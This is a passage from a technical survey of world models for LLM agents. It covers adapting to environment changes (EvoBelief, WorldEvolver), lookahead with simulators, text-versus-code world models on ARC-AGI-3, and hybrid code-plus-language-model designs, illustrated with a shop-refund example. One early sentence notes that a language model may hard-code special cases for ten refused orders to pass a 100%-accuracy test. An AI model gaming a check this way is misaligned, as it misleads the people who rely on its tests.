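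Agents can also fail to respond to a clear signal. *StressWeb* (2026) disturbs websites in controlled ways. When the researchers remapped a site's controls, 96% of runs contained the same action twice in a row, compared with 58% on the undisturbed site. An agent that repeats a failed click isn't using the evidence that its world model is wrong.

### Why old records mislead

The replay test from earlier sections assumes that all the records come from the same environment, which is no longer true once the environment changes. For example, a refund on a 20-day-old order succeeded in May, but the same action fails in June in what looks like the same state. No function of the recorded state and the action can reproduce both results.

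Suppose the shop has 1,000 records from before the change, 200 of them for refunds on orders 15 to 30 days old. It has 50 records from after the change, including 10 refused refunds for orders of that age.

| Program | Old records matched | New records matched | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day window (outdated) | 1,000 of 1,000 | 40 of 50 | 99.0% |
| 14-day window (correct) | 800 of 1,000 | 50 of 50 | 81.0% |

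The correct program scores far lower than the outdated one, so a search that keeps the most accurate draft will keep the outdated program. An acceptance test that requires 100% accuracy will reject both. To pass that test, a language model may then write a special case for each of the ten refused orders.

Testing only on recent records removes the conflict but also discards evidence about rules that haven't changed. A small set of recent records is also more likely to miss rare cases such as split payments.

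Another remedy is to date the evidence and keep both versions of the rule:

```python
window = 14 if state["today"] >= date(2026, 6, 1) else 30
if order["days_since_delivery"] > window:
    return state                          # too late
```

This program matches all 1,050 records, and the old records can still test everything else. The state now has to include the date, and someone has to know which date determines the window. This version would be wrong if the new window applied only to orders placed after 1 June. The method is also easy to abuse, because any single mismatch can be explained away by adding a rule change on that day. A rule change is more credible when several records on each side of the date support it.

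Researchers have mostly argued for version tracking and similar remedies without testing them. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that an agent's stored examples of tool use become invalid when a tool changes. It calls version tracking essential but says that developers rarely implement it. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reusable agent procedures, proposes a life cycle in which developers store procedures with version numbers, watch for declining performance, and revise or retire those that no longer work. Neither survey measures how much these practices help.

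### WorldEvolver: learning without changing the weights

*Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* presents WorldEvolver, a predictor that keeps learning during use without changing any model parameters. It stores every real transition. Before predicting the result of an action, it retrieves the five stored transitions whose actions share the most words with that action and adds them to the prompt.

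When a prediction differs from what happened, WorldEvolver also has a language model write a general rule to correct the error. Each rule starts with a score of 1, which rises when later observations support the rule and falls when they contradict it. Only rules with a positive score go into the prompt. The agent sees a prediction only if the predictor gave its words a high enough average probability.

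With a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model, the share of predictions that exactly matched the real response rose from 3.6% to 52.9% on ALFWorld, the household game, and from 0.4% to 51.6% on ScienceWorld, the game of science experiments. Most of the gain came from the stored transitions, since the model reached only 7.5% and 2.7% with rules alone. An exact match requires the right wording, which stored examples supply, so the gain in knowledge of the environment is probably smaller. The agents' task success changed much less, and with GPT-5.4-mini it was lower than without a world model in two of four comparisons.

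The experiments didn't include an environment change, and parts of the design could make one hard to handle. The store of transitions only grows, and retrieval ignores dates. In the shop, a refund request would retrieve old successes along with new refusals, with many more successes at first. Outdated rules are also removed slowly. Each contradiction lowers a rule's score by 1 divided by the number of rules. With 20 rules, it takes 20 contradictions to remove a rule that still has its starting score, and more if earlier observations have raised that score. The predictor could learn a new rule in the meantime, but its prompt would then contain both the old rule and the new one.

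### EvoBelief: rules that can lose their standing

*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed for environments that may change. It also leaves the language model frozen, but learned knowledge can affect the agent's actions only after passing a test, and can later lose that influence.

Each piece of knowledge has the form

C ∧ A ⇒ Y

Each hypothesis has the form "if condition C holds and the agent takes action A, the observable effect Y follows". In the shop, C could be "the order arrived at most 30 days ago", A the refund call and Y the status "refunded". The system stores each hypothesis with the cases that support it, the cases that contradict it and a way to test it. It keeps these hypotheses from one episode to the next, but starts new notes about the current situation each time.

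A new hypothesis comes from a wrong prediction or from an open question whose answer would change the agent's next action. The system can keep rival explanations until it has evidence to choose between them. Some of this evidence comes from ordinary work, and the rest comes from experiments. Before each experiment, the system specifies what would count for and against the hypothesis. If the test's condition didn't hold or its result wasn't visible, the test counts as inconclusive.

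A hypothesis becomes a validated rule, which may guide predictions and plans, only if

N_episodes ≥ τ_episodes, N_bindings ≥ τ_bindings and N_tests ≥ τ_tests

Each N counts distinct supporting cases, and each τ is a threshold fixed beforehand. A binding is a particular set of objects that a general rule applies to, such as one order. In environments with many episodes, a rule needs support from at least two bindings in at least two episodes, and at least one of these cases must be independent of any decision the rule influenced. The event that suggested the rule is never enough by itself. An agent's success when acting on a rule doesn't count as new support, which prevents the rule from confirming itself.

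Evidence against a rule can have three results:

- Narrowing limits the rule to the conditions that the remaining evidence still supports. A refund rule might shrink to orders that arrived at most 14 days ago.
- Demotion applies if the remaining evidence no longer meets the thresholds. The rule stops guiding actions but keeps its evidence, so later support can restore it.
- Retirement applies if repeated counterexamples leave the rule with no supporting evidence, and the agent stops using it.

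If no validated rule applies, the agent does what it would have done without the system, unless an experiment is worth running.

### The key that stops working

Wang and colleagues tested this in MiniGrid, the set of grid worlds where WorldCoder also learned about keys and doors. The agent has 24 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and lift a box in the next room. Of the three keys, the red one matches the door but never works. The blue key works for the first 20 episodes and the green key for the next 20, but the agent isn't told about the switch.

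One version of the game has no other surprises. In a second, the agent can lift the box only when its hands are empty and the door is shut. In a third, the key only unlocks the door, and the agent must operate the door again with empty hands to open it. The researchers compared EvoBelief with WorldEvolver and with a frozen world model (the same agent and predictor without any learned rules). All three used Claude Haiku 4.5, and each figure covers 60 episodes.

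| Method | Key switch only: before | After | Door must be shut: before | After | Two-stage door: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen world model | 48.3% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% | 1.7% | 0% |
| WorldEvolver | 20.0% | 26.7% | 0% | 0% | 6.7% | 16.7% |
| EvoBelief | 83.3% | 78.3% | 61.7% | 95.0% | 78.3% | 81.7% |

EvoBelief clearly did best, and it kept working after the switch. But the averages don't show how much the switch hurt performance. The frozen model did no worse after it because it had never learned which key worked. EvoBelief's rise from 61.7% to 95.0% doesn't mean the switch helped, because in the first 20 episodes it was still learning about the box and the door, whose rules stayed the same. The comparison also lacks an agent that had mastered the blue key and couldn't give up that rule, which would have been the best test of whether retiring outdated rules matters.

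A log from one run shows the delay more directly. In episode 5, an experiment validated the rule that the blue key opens the door, but the rule failed in the same episode because it ignored whether the door was locked. The system retired it within three decisions. A better version, validated in episode 6, guided every plan until episode 20, then failed at the first decision of episodes 21 and 22. After these two failures in separate episodes, the system set aside the evidence from before the switch. The agent succeeded again in episode 24, about four episodes after the switch, and validated the rule for the green key in episode 26.

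Setting aside old evidence for one rule avoids both problems with replay described above, because the old records no longer outweigh the new ones and other rules keep their supporting evidence.

The researchers had used the random seeds behind the two harder versions while developing the method. On new seeds for those versions, EvoBelief solved 63.3% of episodes before the switch and 75.8% after it, compared with 2.5% and 0% for the frozen model. When they also renamed every color and room, EvoBelief solved 74.2% and 87.5%, so it wasn't relying on the names.

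When the agent ran no experiments, its success rate fell below 1%, because the crucial rules never gained independent support. The evidence thresholds mattered much less. When a rule could guide actions after a single supporting case, the agent solved 68.3% of episodes, compared with 69.6% for the full system on the same seeds. The researchers report this as a null result. It makes sense in a game without randomness, where one clean observation is usually enough, but the benefit of waiting for more evidence is still unproven.

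### EvoBelief in a household that stays the same

The ALFWorld results measure learning in a static environment. Without access to past transitions, the agent using Claude Haiku 4.5 had a success rate of 66.4% with EvoBelief, 42.5% with the frozen world model and 35.1% with WorldEvolver. Using GPT-5.4, it had a success rate of 76.1% with EvoBelief, 44.8% with the frozen model and 61.9% with WorldEvolver. When every agent could also look up past transitions, EvoBelief's lead over WorldEvolver shrank to 9.7 points with Haiku and 4.5 points with GPT-5.4, and the GPT-5.4 difference could easily be due to chance.

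EvoBelief includes no experiments in which the environment changes. The system learned its rules from ordinary play, and most decisions that used a rule were in a different type of task from the one where the system had validated it. This is evidence that the rules can be reused across task types, but not that the system can cope with change.

### Change, chance or a misread order

A failed prediction doesn't always mean that the environment has changed. If the shop refuses a refund on a 20-day-old order, it may have shortened its refund window, but the tool may also have had a temporary fault, or the agent may have missed that the item was a final sale. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that when a model simulates several different futures, the agent can't tell whether they differ because the current state is uncertain or because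 the environment is random. The paper proposes letting the agent query the model directly about the current state, which could help it rule out a misread order before it considers other explanations.

Systems also need to treat inconclusive results carefully. Across four ALFWorld runs, validated rules changed 1,115 of EvoBelief's decisions. In 199 of these cases, the rule predicted that the agent would reach a container and see its contents, but the container was closed, so the system couldn't confirm the whole prediction. Counting those cases as failures would have made a useful rule look unreliable.

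Random failures are harder to deal with. Suppose the refund tool fails at random 2% of the time and the agent drops a rule after any two failures. Over 100 refunds, it has a 60% chance of dropping a rule that is still correct. If it waits for two failures in a row, the chance falls to about 4%. But waiting also makes it slower to notice the new return window, which blocks only some refunds. If one request in five is for an order between 15 and 30 days old, it takes 30 requests on average to get two refusals in a row. The agent would notice the change much sooner if it compared orders of similar age.

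When outcomes are always partly random, the agent has to compare probabilities. Suppose order lookups used to time out 35% of the time, and the agent wants to know whether the rate has doubled to 70%. A time-out is twice as likely under the new rate (0.70 / 0.35), while a reply is a bit less than half as likely (0.30 / 0.65). The agent multiplies these ratios as results come in, and once the product reaches a chosen limit, it concludes that the rate has changed.

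With a limit of 100, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, and a real change takes about 20 lookups to detect. Raising the limit to 1,000 lowers the maximum chance of a false alarm to 0.1%, but detection then takes nearly 30 lookups. The false-alarm guarantee covers a single count that starts at a fixed moment. An agent that doesn't know when a change might come has to keep restarting the count, and each restart brings another chance of a false alarm.

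The right limit depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the agent is slow to accept the 14-day window, the shop pays refunds it doesn't owe. If the agent accepts a change that never happened, it refuses refunds to customers who are entitled to them. EvoBelief's thresholds are numbers of cases rather than probabilities, and Wang and colleagues say random environments would need statistical tests instead.

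### What experiments cost

In the two harder versions of MiniGrid, EvoBelief spent only about four steps per episode on experiments, out of a limit of 24. It still used fewer calls to the language model than the frozen agent, 98 per episode compared with 178, because it finished sooner. But in the shop, testing whether a 20-day-old order is refundable may mean paying a real refund. The researchers suggest risk limits or human approval for experiments that are costly or can't be undone, but they haven't tested either.

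Experiments may also fail to detect a relaxed rule. EvoBelief runs an experiment only if no validated rule answers the question. If it has a validated rule that refunds fail after 14 days, it would not test a 20-day-old order when the shop returns to a 30-day limit. The MiniGrid switch didn't test this situation, because the blue key stopped working just as the green key started working, and the failure gave the agent a reason to try other keys.

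The agent shouldn't need experiments to detect changes to a rule that the shop sets itself. The shop knows the date of the change and can update the written rule or the program that day. If another company controls the rule, the agent can regularly reread the published policy, which takes little effort and would also reveal a longer window. Experiments and statistical tests are more useful for changes that nobody announces, such as a tool that starts to time out more often.

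## Do agents act better with an explicit or executable world model?

A correct prediction helps an agent only if it leads to a better action. Suppose the shop agent is about to refund the $40 gift-card order as store credit, which is correct. A predictor that confirms this doesn't improve the action. If the agent is instead about to promise a refund to a bank card, the predictor could prevent the mistake, but only if the agent queries it, understands the prediction and changes its plan.

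The agent may never ask the world model for a prediction, or it may treat a simulated refund as one that has already happened. A planner may also exploit the model's errors, as described earlier. Every prediction takes time and tokens that the agent could have used to look up the order. Researchers therefore have to measure task success as well as prediction accuracy, because the two often diverge.

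### How lookahead with language models began

Lookahead of this kind goes back to RAP, the block-stacking system from the first section, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2023.

*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024) applied the idea to websites with a system called WebDreamer. Before the agent acts, a language model describes the likely result of each candidate action, and the agent takes the most promising one. On three benchmarks, WebDreamer did substantially better than agents that only react to each page.

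The alternative is to search on the real website by clicking, looking at the result and going back. WebDreamer's results were competitive with this kind of search, and it was four to five times more efficient. Searching on a live site is also often impractical, because an agent can't go back after an action such as placing an order. The team also trained a predictor with 7 billion parameters on 3.1 million synthetic web interactions. It performed about as well as GPT-4o, and better after further training on the specific site.

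### Simulating a purchase before making it

*From Word to World* (Li and colleagues) tested lookahead on an action that can't be undone. In WebShop, the simulated online shop, buying a product ends the task. Before buying a product, an agent simulated the purchase in the predictor. It bought the product only if the simulated purchase succeeded, and otherwise kept shopping. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed for each number of checks allowed.

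| Agent | No checks | Up to 2 | Up to 4 | Up to 10 | Up to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.0 | 7.5 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 17.7 | 33.3 | 27.1 | 29.4 | 25.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.1 | 23.6 | 23.6 | 23.1 | 25.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.0 | 31.0 | 29.5 | 28.0 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4o | 29.4 | 32.4 | 33.9 | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| GPT-5 | 51.0 | 53.3 | 53.8 | 53.3 | 51.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 65.0 | 64.0 | 62.0 |

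Every agent did better with checks than without them, whatever the limit. But only GPT-4-turbo improved a lot, from 17.7% to 33.3% with two checks, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 61% to 62%. Judging from the percentages, each agent attempted between 100 and 200 tasks, so a gain of a few points for any one agent could be due to chance.

More checks didn't always help. Li and colleagues think this is because repeated checking changes the agent's history and so its behavior, which makes the predictions less reliable. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. GPT-4o also kept improving up to 50 checks. Some agents may also have run out of steps after too many rejected purchases.

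How much a check helps depends on how often the agent is wrong. Suppose a predictor catches 75% of bad purchases but rejects 10% of good ones. If an agent gets 40 of 100 purchases wrong, the predictor catches 30 mistakes and rejects 6 good purchases. If the agent gets only 4 wrong, the predictor catches 3 mistakes and rejects about 10 good purchases, so the agent may do better without it. A very weak agent doesn't gain much either, because it still has to find the right product after a rejection. This may be why GPT-4o-mini hardly improved.

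A predictor can also help an agent by generating its training data, even if the agent never consults the predictor when acting. Li and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 successful runs, either from the real environment or from the predictor. The simulated runs worked as well as the real ones on SciWorld, the game of science experiments, and were competitive on WebShop. But training the predictor took 40,000 real runs for SciWorld and 70,000 for WebShop, so this method saves real interaction only if people reuse the predictor many times.

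### Agents with a perfect simulator

*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models that accept both images and text on four kinds of task: crossing a grid of ice with holes in it, finding a place in a 3D scene, moving objects with a robot arm, and solving Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle. At any step, the agent could try an action in an exact copy of the environment before taking it in the real one, so the simulated results were always right.

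| Model | Success without simulator | Success with simulator | Tasks where the agent used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35% | 27% | 99.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 42% | 38% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 20% | 20% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 40% | 34% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 37% | 33% | 22% |

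Six of the nine models did worse with the simulator. Each average covers nearly 700 tasks, so a four-point drop for one model could be chance, but six drops against two small gains are hard to explain that way. Telling the agents to simulate every action first lowered average success further.

The team also asked the models questions about images and let them use a video generator as the simulator. GPT-5 never used it, and accuracy hardly changed for any model.

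Qian and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the cases where the simulator had helped or hurt. In the agent tasks, the common failures were repeating actions, planning repeatedly without making progress, and misreading the simulated result. In the image questions, the models often simulated the answer they already favored, and a vague request could produce a video that seemed to confirm it. The researchers suggest simulating several possibilities and comparing them. The classification depends on GPT-4o's judgment, but these failures would explain why accurate predictions didn't help.

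Agents that called the simulator more often succeeded less often. This doesn't show that the extra calls hurt performance, because agents probably make more calls on harder tasks.

The experiment's design may explain part of the result. In the published procedure, simulated and real steps count toward the same limit, so an agent that simulates each move before making it has only half as many real moves. Having fewer real moves is a drawback of lookahead, but it doesn't mean the agent failed to understand the simulator.

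The agents also had no planner. A search program with an exact copy of Sokoban could try thousands of move sequences, while these agents had to choose each simulation themselves and remember the result. None solved more than 14% of the Sokoban levels. WorldCoder did much better on a different set of Sokoban levels by giving a program it had written to a planner. The models also differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that giving a language model a simulator does not replace systematic search.

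### Large changes in accuracy, small changes in success

By contrast, the software in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* gives the agent predictions without the agent requesting them. In a preliminary test, the researchers gave the same agent no predictions, poor ones or perfect ones, and compared its actions with a teacher's. Compared with no predictions, perfect ones made the agent agree with the teacher more often, and poor ones made it agree less often. So a language model can use good predictions, although choosing the same next action as a teacher is much easier than finishing a task.

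In the main experiments with WorldEvolver, the paper's system, large changes in prediction accuracy hardly affected success. Clearing its memory before each run of ScienceWorld (called SciWorld above) reduced the share of exactly correct predictions from 51.6% to 20.7%. In a similar planning test, clearing the memory before each task lowered the agents' success rate by only 1.1 percentage points.

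One reason is that many wrong predictions don't change the agent's action, and the agent can often correct those that do once it sees the real result. The planning test was also more lenient, because agents had five attempts at each task, kept their memory between attempts, and were scored only on their best attempt.

Bad predictions can make an agent perform much worse. On ALFWorld, a household game, one version of the GPT-5.4-mini agent solved 50.0% of tasks without a world model but only 30.6% with a competing system that predicts several steps ahead.

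WorldEvolver also takes three or four language-model calls per move instead of one. The agent drafts an action, the predictor forecasts the result, and the agent chooses again. If the agent chooses a different action, the predictor makes a second forecast so that the system can learn from it. Another call is needed when a wrong forecast requires a new rule.

### Should a coding agent write its theory as text or as a program?

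The most direct comparison of written rules with a code world model is Rodionov's study of July 2026. He used ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of puzzle games without instructions, and compared four versions of the same coding agent:

- The textual version had to keep a written description of how the game works.
- The executable version also had to maintain a program that simulates the game, along with code for planning.
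- The simplification version had the same task, with regular prompts to make its program simpler and more general.
- The verification version also received a fixed program structure, templates and the replay tools described in the section on repair.

Rodionov ran each version with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at two levels of reasoning effort, "high" and "xhigh", on the 25 public games. The score depends on the levels an agent completes and the number of actions it needs. A score of 100 means the agent completed every level as efficiently as first-time human players.

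| Model and effort | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification | Token cost, verification ÷ textual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 | 3.3 |

Simplification usually helped, but requiring a program didn't help by itself. The executable version scored lower than the textual one in three of the four settings, including both with GPT-5.5. Rodionov attributes this to the work of maintaining a simulator, which takes effort away from solving the game.

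The verification version came first every time. If all four versions were equally good, the chance of this would be 1 in 256, so the advantage is probably real, though it was sometimes small. With GPT-5.5 at xhigh, verification scored only 2.3 points more than text and cost more than three times as much. Cost here weights each kind of token by its list price, since output costs much more than text the model has already processed.

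Raising reasoning effort from high to xhigh also seems to have been a better use of money than adding verification. The textual version at xhigh outscored the verification version at high with both models. With GPT-5.5, it scored 72.5 against 65.6 and used a third as many tokens.

Each version played each game only once per setting, so luck affects the averages a lot. A single game can change an average by up to 4 points. With GPT-5.5 at xhigh, the verification version scored 4.8 on one game where the textual version scored 90.6 and the simplification version scored 100. That one run lowered the verification version's average by more than its final lead over the textual version. Differences of two or three points therefore mean little by themselves.

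It is also unclear which part of the verification version helped, because it added a fixed structure, templates, test programs and an instruction to match every recorded screen exactly, all at once. Rodionov didn't test verification without simplification. A simpler agent with the same templates might have done just as well.

All four versions could write and run Python. Even the textual agent could write a short script to test an idea or search for a route, and reuse it later in the same game. The study therefore shows what an agent gains from having to maintain a complete simulator, but it did not test how agents perform without code.

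### The follow-up with GPT-5.6 Sol

Rodionov then compared the textual and verification versions using slightly improved software and a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. "Max" is an effort level above xhigh.

| Effort and version | Score | Levels unsolved, of 183 | Actions in the game | Token cost, in millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xhigh, textual | 92.3 | 5 | Not reported | 32.3 |
| Xhigh, verification | 99.0 | 0 | 8,347 | 90.8 |
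| Max, textual | 96.0 | 0 | 10,111 | 30.6 |
| Max, verification | 98.8 | 0 | 7,758 | 103.5 |

At max effort, the textual agent completed every level without maintaining a simulator, and it used 41% fewer actions than the human baseline of 17,135. Adding verification raised the score by another 2.8 points but used 3.4 times as many tokens. This time, more reasoning did not fully substitute for verification, since the agent with verification scored higher at xhigh effort than the textual agent did at max.

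Whether verification is worth the extra tokens depends on the consequences of each action. At max effort, the version with verification needed 23% fewer actions than the textual version. That difference hardly matters in a puzzle game, but it could in a shop where a wrong action pays out real money.

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the public games, so their training data may have included descriptions of the games or their solutions. Rodionov removed the games' names, hid any mention of the benchmark and blocked web access, but a model could still recognize a game from its screen. The textual version might then perform better than it would on a new game, because the agent would have less to discover. The same could be true of the other versions, so the effect on the comparison is unclear.

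ARC Prize reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the benchmark's standard software, and 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing a long history. That 37-point difference is more than twice the largest gap between Rodionov's four versions in any one setting. The models and games differ, but how well an agent tracks its history may matter more than whether it writes its theory as text or code.

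### A program against a language model in Atari games

Rodionov's agents could decide how to use their programs. In *Mind-Studio*, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) kept the planner the same and changed only the source of its predictions. In their system, a language model writes a simulator for an Atari game from recorded play and a short file describing the game's layout and controls. Another language model chooses the actions during play. Before each choice, it sees a preview of the result of holding each available action for 8 frames, or 16 in Skiing.

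The previews came from the program, from the planner's own language model, from PoE-World's collection of small programs, or from the real game. The researchers repeated the test with five planners. A preview counted as accurate only if it gave the player's exact position on the screen. The last column of the table compares the planners' final scores when they used the program's previews with their scores when they used the language model's.

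| Game | Accurate previews, language model | Accurate previews, program | Program better / equal / worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skiing | 5% | 27% | 1 / 4 / 0 |
| Assault | 7% | 91% | 4 / 1 / 0 |
| Alien | 2% | 34% | 1 / 1 / 3 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 22% | 19% | 0 / 5 / 0 |

In Assault, a shooting game, the program was far more accurate than the language model, and the planners usually scored higher with it. In Alien, the program was also more accurate, but three of the five planners did worse with it. The language model's low accuracy isn't surprising, since it had to work out exact screen coordinates without running any code.

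Dong and colleagues report 56 comparisons between two sources of different accuracy. The more accurate source led to a better result in 16, a worse result in 12 and a tie in 28. The split between wins and losses is close to what chance would produce. Dong and colleagues take the results as confirmation that accuracy is a useful guide to success, but their count of 44 equal or better results includes the 28 ties.

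Even perfect previews gave no clear advantage. Planners that saw previews from the real game scored higher than those using the program in 4 of 20 cases, the same in 9 and lower in 7. Each result comes from a single run, so luck explains some of this. The previews also covered only a fraction of a second, and better predictions can't help much if they don't reach far enough ahead to show which action is best. In Skiing, for example, holding left for 16 frames turns the skier so far that they almost stop, so previewing that action is little help in working out how to steer well.

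### Code that only blocks invalid moves

An agent that fails mostly by breaking the rules may not need a complete simulator. In Lehrach and colleagues' games, many of the planner's wins came from its opponent's illegal moves. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026), which Lehrach also co-wrote, gives a similar example from a chess competition between language models, where illegal moves caused 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses.

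They solve this by having the language model write two short functions, one that proposes a move and one that checks whether a move is legal. Whenever the program makes an illegal move or crashes, play stops and the language model revises the code using the error messages. In the finished agent, the language model chooses a move and the code checks it. If the move is illegal, the model gets a warning and chooses again.

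A function that checks legality determines whether an action is possible but not what happens next, so it covers only a small part of the transition function. Lou and colleagues argue that writing the rest is more work than necessary when a simple strategy is good enough, and that searching through a simulator doesn't use the language model's own sense of strategy.

The method worked on all 145 text games tested, including chess and checkers, with no illegal moves in new test runs. For the 32 games used in further comparisons, the code took an average of 14.5 rounds of revision. In 16 two-player games, Gemini 2.5 Flash with the check won 56.3% of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won 38.2%. In 16 single-player games, Flash with the check earned an average reward of 0.745, compared with 0.707 for Pro and 0.673 for Flash without the check. The check helped, but these are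 older models, and newer ones may make fewer illegal moves.

This method relies on the environment to reject illegal moves. If the shop's refund tool rejects an order that is too old, the agent can learn that rule from the error. If the tool pays a gift-card refund to a bank card without returning an error, the agent can't learn the policy this way, and someone has to write it into the check. Even then, the code can only block forbidden refunds and can't predict whether an allowed one will satisfy the customer.

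Lou and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash write code that chooses every move in the single-player games, so the finished agent needed no language model. This code is a policy, not a world model. Its average reward was 0.870, slightly above the 0.844 of GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort, although GPT-5.2 did better in five games and the code in only three. Running the code costs almost nothing, whereas the tests of GPT-5.2, with and without extended reasoning, cost about $640. This excludes the cost of writing the code, which took an average of 89 rounds of revision per game. The team didn't try this in two-player games, where a good policy often has to search through the opponent's possible replies, which would require a full code world model.

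## Which environments suit which form, and how are the forms combined?

The shop agent has to predict both the outcome of a refund and what the customer will say next. A few lines of code can capture the refund rules, but nobody can write down the rules for the customer's replies, so a single form of world model is unlikely to suit both.

Chu and colleagues sort environments by the laws that govern them. Physics governs the physical world, programs govern the digital world, and events in the social world depend on people's beliefs, goals and norms. The scheme also includes a scientific world, where researchers only partly know the mechanisms and must test predictions by experiment. Real systems mix these worlds, as the shop does. Board games have no obvious place in this scheme. Li and colleagues list the game programs by Lehrach's team under a separate heading, abstract worlds, with logic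 puzzles and planning problems.

### Four properties of an environment

The best form for an environment seems to depend on four more practical properties. The entries below are judgments, not measurements.

| Environment | Can someone write down the rules? | Can the agent observe the state? | Chance and human behavior | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board games | Yes, usually briefly | Fully in chess, partly in poker | Known odds, plus an opponent | A fixed set of moves |
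| Software tools | Yes, with access to the code or policy | Mostly, through queries | Little, apart from faults | Records with fixed fields |
| Live websites | Usually only the site's owner can | Only what the pages show | Other users, changing stock | Fixed layouts with new content |
| Conversations | The policy, but not the person | The words, but not the intentions | Decisive | Any sentence |
| Physical tasks | The basic laws, but contact and friction only roughly | Through imperfect sensors | Some noise, sometimes people | Continuous movement and images |

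Whether an environment's rules are available depends on who is building the world model. An online shop's developers can copy its refund rules into a program, but a customer's shopping agent can't read the code on the shop's server, so it has to infer the rules from the pages it sees.

Code can model random environments, because probabilistic programs can draw random values. Human behavior is harder to model in code because its probabilities are unknown, and open-ended outputs make predictions harder to check.

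### How well each form fits

In the next table, E marks a cell that rests on experiments from earlier sections and A marks one that rests on argument.

| Environment | Weights alone | Predicted states | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board games | Unreliable after unusual moves unless training includes them (E) | Too slow for deep search (A) | Very good when the rules are simple, worse with complex scoring (E) |
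| Software tools | Training on consequences helps, but knowledge goes out of date (E) | Good if the predictor can look up records (E) | Good if the owner shares the rules (A) |
| Live websites | Brittle after training on one page design (E) | Looking ahead beats only reacting to each page (E) | Impractical for outsiders (A) |
| Conversations | Broad knowledge of how people talk (A) | Plausible replies that are hard to check (A) | Suits the policy but not the person (A) |
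| Physical tasks | Training on consequences helps in text versions of household tasks (E) | Nearly perfect in a text household (E), unproven with real sensors (A) | Works for a simple robot search, poor for continuous movement (E) |

Many of these experiments used older models or simplified environments. The household results come from text-only games, so they are little evidence of how well a robot would do, since it must also recognize objects such as drawers before using them. Dainese's team found that programs work much less well for continuous movement, even in simulation. Good results on web pages also depend on the facts available, as the WebShop predictor showed when it invented search results.

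The evidence is weakest for conversations. Li and colleagues map published systems by form and type of world, and the only empty cell is code for social worlds, though such systems may still be possible. Their survey does describe a project that swapped the roles in 384,000 real conversations to train a model to write the user's messages. But benchmarks such as τ-bench use language models as customers, so a predictor could do well there by learning how a language model talks, which may not be how real customers talk.

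### Code for the rules, a language model for the content

The most direct combination gives each part of the environment the form that suits it. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Web World Models*, split the state into a part x that code maintains and a part y that a language model writes. After an action a, the program f runs first and the language model π then writes content to fit the result:

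x′ = f(x, a), then y′ ~ π(y | x′)

The language model can describe a locked door however it likes, but the door stays locked because its status belongs to x. One of the team's seven demonstrations is *AI Spire*, a card game in which players can ask for new cards:

1. After winning a fight, the player types a wish, such as a fireball that burns the enemy and also freezes it.
2. A language model turns the wish into a structured record with a name, a description, a cost and a list of effect codes.
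3. The program checks the record against a fixed format. For example, the cost has to be a whole number and the card has to be one of three types.
4. The program adds the card to the player's deck. When the player uses the card, the program applies the rule that belongs to each effect code.

If the language model is unavailable, the game falls back on stored cards. Developers can test the rules like any other code, and the fixed list of effects prevents a card from doing something the game has no rule for. But the format check can't detect a mismatch between a card's description and its effects. A card described as freezing the enemy would pass even if it had only the code for burning.

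The division is less clear in *AI Alchemy*, a sandbox in which materials react when they touch. If the program has no rule for two materials, the language model invents the result, such as ash from life and fire. The program stores that result as a permanent rule, even if it is a bad one, so the language model writes part of the transition function while the game runs. The program limits some quantities, such as how fast a material decays, but nothing checks whether the reaction makes sense.

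Generated content also has to stay consistent over time. In the team's space-exploration game, the program turns a planet's coordinates into a number that fixes the language model's random choices, so each visit should produce the same planet without anyone storing it. This works only while the model and the prompt stay the same, and a model update could change every planet. The method also conflicts with the formula above when the player has changed something, because a burned forest needs a new description even though its coordinates are the same. The game can also store the first description, which protects against model updates but doesn't account for the player's changes.

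Feng and colleagues don't measure how often the generated text contradicts the program's state. *World Agent* (2026) comes closer to a suitable test, although it gives the language model the harder job of running the world. The paper gives the model a finished world with an explicit state and compares the state after a long run with answers fixed in advance. It also mentions systems in which a language model only proposes changes and a program applies them. That arrangement would suit *AI Alchemy*, because the program could reject proposals that break a rule.

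### Code for the refund, a language model for the reply

In the shop, a program can work out whether the order is eligible and where the money would go, and a language model can predict how the customer will react to the offer. The function below uses the first refund program in this report:

```python
def predict_offer(state, history, offer):
    after = next_state(state, "refund")             # program
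    facts = {
        "eligible":  after != state,
        "to_credit": after["store_credit"] - state["store_credit"],
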